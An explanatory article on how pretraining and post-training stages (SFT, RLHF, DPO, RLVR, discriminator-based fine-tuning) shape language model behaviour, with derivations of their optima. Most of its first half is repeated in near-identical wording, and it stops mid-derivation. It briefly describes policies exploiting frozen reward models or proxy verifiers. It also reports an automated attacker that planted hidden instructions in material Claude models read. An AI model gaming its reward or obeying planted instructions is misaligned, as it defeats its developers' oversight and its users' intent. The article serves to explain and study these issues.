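# Adversarial-style fine-tuning and pretraining: how much of a language model's behaviour each stage determines

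## What are pretraining and adversarial-style fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further to work as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that its Claude 5.5 models were pretrained on large and diverse datasets to acquire language capabilities, then underwent "substantial post-training" to make them effective assistants.

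In much of post-training, the model writes answers, which are then scored. When the scorer is also a trained network, this resembles adversarial training, in which one network learns to produce outputs that another scores highly, or to withstand inputs that another generates. People disagree about how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from the pretraining text and how much from the scoring, partly because they interpret the question differently.

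### Training on text

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how the team built six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The team says pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the compute.

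At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next:

$$\ell_t = -\ln P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11 nats. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 250,624 tokens in the large K2-Horizon models' vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4 nats at every position, which is roughly the loss of an untrained network.

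Training adjusts the parameters to lower the sum of these losses. The signal is dense, since a sequence of 8,000 tokens yields about 8,000 separate corrections. The target is always existing text, never something the model wrote during training. Averaged over the corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one in five continuations of a passage is a mistake, the ideal predictor gives the mistake a probability of 0.2. The objective is to reproduce the distribution of the text, and it doesn't measure whether one continuation is better than another.

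Pretraining produces a base model, which does not behave like an assistant. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the usual example. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. The model has learned the answer, but stating it is not the most likely continuation.

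Most developers now add a further stage called midtraining, which in practice means a late stretch of next-token training on selected data before fine-tuning begins. The K2 Team, for example, used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data in this stage, while increasing the length of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase between training stages. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it by its intermediate need for compute and data, and says the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description.

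Midtraining makes it harder to tell how much each stage contributes to a model's behaviour. The K2 Team's midtraining data include transcripts of AI agents at work, in the chat format of the finished assistant, and even its pretraining corpus contains some instruction-following examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a similarly open report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes deliberately adding instructions and worked reasoning to midtraining to prepare the model for later training. The published "base" model has already been through this step. A current base checkpoint that behaves somewhat like an assistant may therefore not have learned to do so from ordinary web text.

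Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the loss and changes the text again. The data are now prompts $x$ paired with example answers $y$, and only the answer counts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the objective as a likelihood to maximise; with the sign flipped to make it a loss, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that pair instructions with responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe for post-training an existing base model, used 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens. It masked out the users' turns, system messages and tool outputs, leaving 27.0 billion tokens that contributed to the loss.

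### Training on scores

In a judged stage nobody supplies the next token. The model receives a prompt, writes a whole answer, and gets one number back. Training then raises the expected score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $r$ is the score and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which researchers call the policy when they train it this way. The answers $y$ come from the policy itself, and that is the main difference from everything above. SFT makes somebody else's tokens more likely. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own tokens more likely at the expense of others.

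*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a common procedure called GRPO. The model being trained writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

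The signal is sparser than in pretraining. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that the Olmo 3 reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average during reinforcement learning. As pretraining text, an attempt of that length would supply about 10,000 losses. If only the final outcome is scored, it supplies one number, and the algorithm has no direct information about which tokens contributed to it. The algorithm also learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, so Chang and colleagues discard prompts that the policy already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves. Judged training of this kind works on behaviour that the model already produces some of the time.

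The score can come from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the policy to score well with the reward model. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the score to discourage the policy from moving away from where it started. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the sample's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. If a base model splits evenly between two answers and the fine-tuned model chooses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base is 0.37 nats.

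Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a related method that takes less compute. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without using a separate reward model or generating new answers during training (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier gives the score. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on code. Verma notes that flattery cannot raise this score, but that if the verifier checks a proxy for the goal, the policy will get good at the proxy.

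### Order and size of the stages

Textbook accounts give the order as SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. Current developers do not all follow it.

| Model | Stages, in order |
|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues: Olmo 3 Think 32B | pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Chang and colleagues: Rufus-Air | (existing base model) SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, three stages of agent training, RLHF |
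| *K2-Horizon*: 375B model | pretraining, midtraining, reinforcement learning of five separate specialists against verifiers, merging of the five, SFT |

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned judge of open-ended quality is the easiest reward to game, and this order gives the policy less time to optimise against it. The K2 Team ended with SFT because testing the merged model exposed gaps that demonstrations could fill, such as unfamiliar formats for agent tools.

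Pretraining usually uses by far the most compute of any stage. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues measured 1,120,912 GPU-hours through the first round of SFT, which both released versions share. The remaining post-training took 96,561 GPU-hours for the reasoning version and 7,128 for the version that answers directly, or about 8% and 0.6% of their totals. Post-training's share of compute was also small in the early days of RLHF. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Türkoğlu quotes 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3.

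There is at least one exception. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which announces a coding model, post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

I would not use these numbers to judge how much each stage influences a model's behaviour, because in Olmo 3, 0.6% of the compute was enough to turn a checkpoint already tuned to write out long reasoning into one that answers without it.

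## What are pretraining and adversarial-style fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build it in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further to work as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that its Claude 5.5 models were pretrained on large and diverse datasets to acquire language capabilities, then given "substantial post-training" to make them effective assistants.

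Much of post-training consists of having the model write answers and scoring them. When the scorer is also a trained network, this resembles adversarial training, in which one network learns to produce outputs that another accepts, or to withstand inputs that another generates. Researchers disagree about how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from the pretraining text and how much from the scoring, partly because they interpret the question differently.

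### Training on text

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how the team built six open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The team says pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the compute.

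At every position in the text the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next:

$$\ell_t = -\ln P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11 nats. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 250,624 tokens in the 375B model's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4 nats at every position, which is roughly the loss of an untrained network.

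Training adjusts the parameters to lower the sum of these losses. The signal is dense, since a sequence of 8,000 tokens yields about 8,000 corrections. The target is always existing text, never something the model wrote during training. Averaged over the corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one in five continuations of a passage is a mistake, the ideal predictor gives the mistake a probability of 0.2, because the objective is to reproduce the distribution of the text regardless of which continuations are better.

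Pretraining produces a base model, which does not behave like an assistant. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the usual example. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. The model has learned the answer, but stating it is not the most likely continuation.

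Many developers now add a further stage, midtraining, which in practice means a late stretch of next-token training on selected data before fine-tuning begins. The K2 Team, for example, trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data with the same next-token objective, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase between training stages. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it by its intermediate compute and data requirements, and says the word reportedly came from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

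Midtraining makes it harder to tell which stage produced a behaviour. The K2-Horizon midtraining data include transcripts of AI agents at work, in the same chat format the finished assistant uses, and even the pretraining corpus contains some instruction-following examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a similarly open report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes deliberately adding instructions and worked reasoning to midtraining to prepare the model for later training. The published "base" model has already been through that step. A current base checkpoint that behaves somewhat like an assistant therefore may not have learned to do so from ordinary web text.

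Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the loss and changes the text again. The data are now prompts $x$ paired with example answers $y$, and only the answer counts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the objective as a likelihood to maximise. With the sign flipped to make it a loss, it is, for each example,

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

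Fine-tuning on examples that pair instructions with responses is called instruction tuning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe for post-training an existing base model, used 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens. It masked out the users' turns, system messages and tool outputs, leaving 27.0 billion tokens that contributed to the loss.

### Training on scores

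In a judged stage nobody supplies the next token. The model receives a prompt, writes a whole answer, and gets one number back. Training then raises the expected score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $r$ is the score and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which researchers call the policy when they train it this way. The answers $y$ come from the policy itself, and that is the main difference from everything above. SFT makes somebody else's tokens more likely. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own tokens more likely at the expense of others.

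GRPO is a common procedure, which *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses and summarises. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

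The signal is sparser than in pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average during reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a text of that length would supply about 10,000 losses, roughly one per token. When only the outcome is scored, the attempt supplies one number, and the algorithm has no direct information about which tokens were responsible for it. The algorithm also learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, so Chang and colleagues discard prompts that the policy already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves. Judged training of this kind works on behaviour that the model already produces some of the time.

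The score can come from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The policy then trains to score well with the reward model. To discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point, developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the score. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first's probability divided by the second's. If a base model gives each of two answers half the time and the fine-tuned model gives one of them 90% of the time, the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base is 0.37 nats.

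Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a related method that needs less compute. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier computes the score. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on a piece of code. Flattery can't raise the score, but Verma warns that the verifier can still check the wrong thing. If it checks a proxy for the goal, the policy learns to do well on the proxy.

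### Order and size of the stages

Introductory accounts give the order as SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. Current developers do not all follow it.

| Model | Stages, in order |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Rufus-Air | (existing base model) SFT; reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following; three stages of agent training; RLHF |
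| K2-Horizon 375B | pretraining, midtraining, reinforcement learning of five separate specialists against verifiers, merging of the five, SFT |

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because its reward comes from a learned judge of open-ended quality, which they consider the reward most vulnerable to gaming. Running it last shortens the time the policy spends optimising against that judge. The K2 Team ended with SFT because tests of the merged model revealed gaps that demonstrations could fill, such as unfamiliarity with some formats for agent tools.

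Pretraining usually takes far more compute than any other stage. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues measured 1,120,912 GPU-hours up to and including a first round of SFT that both released versions share. The remaining post-training took 96,561 GPU-hours for the reasoning version and 7,128 for the version that answers directly, or about 8% and 0.6% of their totals. Post-training was also a small share for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Türkoğlu quotes 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining its base model, GPT-3. There is at least one exception. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training this coding model took more compute than pretraining its base model.

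A stage's share of compute is a poor measure of how much it affects behaviour, though. In Olmo 3, that last 0.6% of compute turned a checkpoint already tuned on long written-out reasoning into a model that answers without it.

### Three forms of adversarial-style fine-tuning

Developers choose a pretraining corpus before training starts and don't change it in response to the model's errors. In adversarial-style fine-tuning, a learned judge scores the model's outputs or an attacker chooses its inputs, so training targets the model's current weaknesses. This fine-tuning takes three forms, in which the model learns to pass a discriminator, score well under a reward model, or withstand an attacker's prompts.

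A discriminator is a model trained to distinguish reference answers from the policy's. In the method of Bou and colleagues, it receives the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs A for "reference" or B for "generated". The policy's reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to A, or zero if the output is badly formatted. One of their tasks is to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. Real abstracts are plentiful, and no program could check whether an invented one is good. The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest answers, because a difference such as length or phrasing no longer helps it tell them from reference answers once the policy has matched it. The researchers also skip updates to the discriminator when its recent accuracy is too high, because the policy would then get no useful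 signal.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a version that also keeps a verifier. Its discriminator compares human-written answers only with model answers that have passed the verifier, so it cannot rely on mistakes to tell them apart.

RLHF trains a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model estimates which of two answers people would prefer, whereas a discriminator estimates where an answer came from. In the classic version, developers train the reward model once and then freeze it. The policy's answers keep changing and can drift away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Any error in the frozen reward model also remains, so the policy can exploit it. Whether this makes RLHF adversarial in a strict sense depends on the mathematics of its objective.

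One form of adversarial-style fine-tuning uses an attacker, either a person or another model, to search for prompts that bring out behaviour the developer does not want. The developer trains the model to respond acceptably to those prompts, and the attacker then searches again against the updated model. Anthropic reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models to plant hidden instructions in material that the model reads while it works. On coding tasks, 58% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. This was a test and not a training run, so it does not show which stage of training made the difference. The comparison may also favour the newer model, because the attacker was trained against older ones.

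RLVR doesn't meet the definition because its judge is a fixed program, not a learned model. It otherwise works the same way as RLHF, so an effect that appears under both probably does not come from the learned judge.

### What "determine" can mean

Chang and colleagues call SFT "a capability-building stage" and also write that it "elicits much of the model's capability". These claims differ because elicitation means making a model reliably do what it could already do with low probability, so a stage that only elicits capabilities doesn't build new ones.

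To tell them apart, researchers need to measure what a model can do at all. They commonly use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5% on it and a pass@64 of about 96%. When k is high, lucky guesses also raise the score, particularly if the answer is a short number.

A base model and an assistant can hold the same facts and still behave completely differently by default, as the quiz about capitals shows. Training can even move a model's default performance and what it can do within many attempts in opposite directions. In Verma's runs, on small models and a small budget, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three. Whether that training improved the model depends on which measure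 is used.

A model also has dispositions, which are its tendencies in situations that its training did not explicitly cover. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert search sessions, hundreds of which included a second search after thin results. Given a real question and mediocre results, the model answered after one search. It had not learned when a second search was worth making. Some researchers explain broader traits, such as honesty, by the character the model has learned to play.

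Finally, a later stage may weaken what an earlier stage taught. Every stage of the Rufus-Air recipe updates the same parameters, and Chang and colleagues say explicitly that their ordering does not protect earlier gains. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, their model's score fell from 67.8 just after the stage that trained for it to 65.6 at the end of the pipeline. On Multi-challenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over several turns, the score rose from 55.8 after the relevant stage to 65.8 at the end. The software drop is small enough to be noise, but the ten-point gain, which came from stages aimed at other things, probably is not.

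We therefore have to ask separately which stage matters for what a model can do at all, what it does by default, how it tends to behave in new situations, and what survives further training.

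## Is RLHF a form of adversarial training?

RLHF is not adversarial training in the strict sense. In adversarial training, a judge learns to detect a model's outputs while the model learns to avoid detection. Standard RLHF trains only the model. The comparison is still useful because RLHF trains the model towards high-scoring answers in much the same way, and because both objectives have known optima, which show how much of the result comes from the judge and how much from the starting model.

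### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game for two networks. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the reference data and not from the generator. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data and $p_{\text{model}}$ the distribution of the generator's samples, the objective is

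$$\min_{\text{model}} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\ln D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{model}}}[\ln(1 - D(y))]$$

Training the discriminator $D$ raises this quantity and training the generator lowers it. This version of the game is zero-sum, meaning the generator's loss is the negative of the discriminator's (*NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, 2017).

The best discriminator against a fixed generator is easy to find. A single sample $y$ contributes $p_{\text{ref}}(y) \ln D(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y) \ln(1 - D(y))$, and setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives

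$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

An answer that is three times as common in the reference data as in the model's output scores 0.75. The score measures relative frequency, not quality, so a mistake that people make more often than the model does scores above 0.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues then substitute $D^*$ into the objective, which leaves the generator minimising, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. This reaches its minimum only when $p_{\text{model}} = p_{\text{ref}}$, where $D^*$ is one half everywhere. Next-token training has the same target distribution. The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training alternates between small updates to each network, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained for too long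 without updating the discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the game to behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as controlling a simulated robot. The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert faced. SFT is the same method applied to text, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Errors compound in behavioural cloning because a small mistake puts the policy in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

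Ho and Ermon let the policy act for itself and trained a discriminator to tell its pairs of situation and action from the expert's. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classified as the expert's. Apart from the effect of a term that rewards randomness, the ideal policy under this objective encounters each situation, and takes each action in it, as often as the expert does. On a simulated humanoid, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one of the nine tasks, and the adversarial method needed about as much practice as training the expert from the true reward.

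Language models have a similar mismatch, called exposure bias, because they train on contexts written by people but generate from contexts that contain their own output. Several groups built adversarial text generators to remove it. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found that plain next-token training did better. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the discriminator's gradient can't pass through it to the generator as it can with images. Most of the text generators relied instead on noisy reinforcement learning estimates. Many also produced only a narrow range of sentences, which the usual quality scores didn't penalise.

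Caccia and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random, to compare systems at equal diversity. In one synthetic test, another network defined the true distribution, and lower scores meant better samples. The best of four adversarial generators scored 6.91. The next-token model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, so sampling less randomly was enough to beat the adversarial systems on quality. The next-token model also beat them when the comparison included diversity. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) found the same, while *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap, with slightly better global consistency but worse local consistency. All of these experiments used small models that were still learning to write, so they provide little evidence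 about using a discriminator to fine-tune a large pretrained model, as some recent systems do.

### What RLHF optimises

Each comparison behind a reward model consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the resulting loss for the reward model $r$:

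$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have the same score, people would choose each one half the time. They would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the gap between the scores is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the gaps, so these percentages stay the same.

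The policy $\pi$ then trains to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model from which this training starts, and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of divergence from it. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

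This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

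The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, put the result in terms of odds. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

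On this logarithmic scale, the contributions of the starting model and the judge add up. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer scores 1 point more than all the others. The last term is then 10, and the odds of that answer rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model gave the answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, the optimal policy gives it about 69%. If the reference model gave it 1 in a billion, the optimal policy gives it about 0.002%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

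The penalty explains why the probability of the first of these answers stops at 69%. Assuming the other answers have a reward of 0, a policy that always gave the first answer would get a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference would be ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. The penalty would be 0.92, leaving a net reward of 0.08. At 69%, the average reward is 0.69 and the penalty for a divergence of 5.71 nats is 0.57, leaving a net reward of 0.12.

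The figures are sensitive to the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$. The one-in-a-billion answer would reach even odds with a reward gap of about 2.1, or with the original gap and a $\beta$ of about 0.048. So the formula puts no fixed limit on how far a judge can move a model, except that an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Li and Liu point out that language models rarely assign an exact zero, because the function that produces their token probabilities gives every token a positive value.

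In practice, an answer can be too unlikely to reinforce even if its probability is above zero. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, but a real algorithm can only reward answers that the policy has generated. In 10,000 attempts, the policy will generate an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about once, and will almost certainly not generate one with a probability of one in a billion.

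### Why one objective spreads probability and the other concentrates it

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and pretraining and RLHF minimise it in opposite directions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) formulates pretraining as minimising the divergence of the text distribution from the model, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This is the forward KL, an average over what people wrote. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is an average over what the policy generates.

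Suppose that 5% of the answers to some question take an unusual view, and that a model omits this view entirely but otherwise keeps the right proportions. The forward KL is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to answers that occur. The reverse KL is only 0.05 nats, because it is averaged over the answers the model writes, which never include the missing ones. Next-token training minimises the forward KL, so it pushes a model to leave some probability on everything people write, including errors, jokes and bad code. Rafailov and colleagues use the example of a misconception that half of people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

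The direction of the KL matters most when a policy can't match its target exactly. RLHF also has a much more concentrated target, which can turn a majority preference into near-certainty. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have a reward gap of 1, so that people prefer the better one 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy also gives the better answer 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it gives that answer 99.995% of the time.

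Even a slight preference can have a large effect. A reward gap of 0.3 means that people choose one answer only 57% of the time, but at the same $\beta$ it multiplies that answer's odds by 20. If the reward model gives slightly but consistently higher rewards to longer answers or a particular tone, the optimal policy shifts strongly towards them. Answers with exactly equal rewards keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model. So if one of two equally good phrasings disappears during training, the cause must be either small differences in the reward or imperfect optimisation.

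### How far the analogy holds

In both kinds of training, the policy generates answers and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, regardless of why they scored well. The reward model and the discriminator can even have the same loss function. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, trained a discriminator on pairs of replies to the same message, one by a person and one by a machine. Its loss is the reward model's loss given above, with the human reply in place of the preferred answer.

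The researchers trained the generator and the discriminator in turns. In each attack phase, they held the discriminator fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a generator to score well on it, as in RLHF but without the KL penalty. In an early round, the generator answered the question "Why does anything exist?" in ungrammatical mock-biblical English, and the discriminator classified the answer as human. The researchers then retrained the discriminator on the outputs of all the generators so far, and after about 30 rounds its accuracy was still above 75%. A discriminator trained only against the latest generator fell below 50% on some of the earlier ones.

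RLHF can run in rounds too. In each round, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and train the policy again. Chaudhari and colleagues call this iterated RLHF. Retraining the reward model can correct scores that the policy has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues' results suggest keeping the old comparisons in each round, although they used a discriminator as the judge and their models were small.

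Within a single round, however, the reward model stays frozen, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes when it sets out the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues warned about this situation, in which a generator trains for a long time without updates to the model that scores its output. It leads to the over-optimisation for which RLHF is known.

Retraining the reward model doesn't make RLHF a zero-sum game. A discriminator is trained to give the policy's answers lower scores, whereas a reward model is trained to predict people's choices, and its training objective has no term for lowering the policy's scores. If people like the policy's new answers, the retrained reward model should score them higher.

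The labels also differ, since a reward model learns which answer is preferred, not where an answer came from. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, both answers in a comparison come from the SFT model, so the reward model may never be trained on a human-written answer. At best, adversarial training produces outputs that match the reference data, so that the discriminator can do no better than chance. A reward model can still rank one answer above another when the policy already writes as well as the people who supplied the demonstrations, so it can push the policy beyond them.

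There is a closer match to a discriminator elsewhere in RLHF, in the KL penalty. For each answer, the penalised reward is

$$r(x, y) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

By the formula for $D^*$, the ratio in the second term is the odds an ideal discriminator would assign when distinguishing the reference model's answers from the policy's. The penalty therefore acts like a discriminator that is always up to date. The algorithm can compute both probabilities directly, so it doesn't need to train a separate discriminator. But the reference model's answers, not people's, serve as the genuine examples, so the penalty preserves the starting model's habits, good or bad.

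RLHF thus trains the policy adversarially, but it does not train the reward model against the policy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) add that training in *Escaping the Verifier*. They start from the same penalised optimum and look for the reward that makes expert answers most likely under it. They find it by repeatedly raising the reward of expert answers and lowering that of the policy's current answers, which makes the reward model the policy's opponent.

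### DPO and RLVR on the same scale

DPO comes from solving the formula for $\pi^*$ the other way round. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The total $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the reward model's loss uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Substituting the expression into that loss gives

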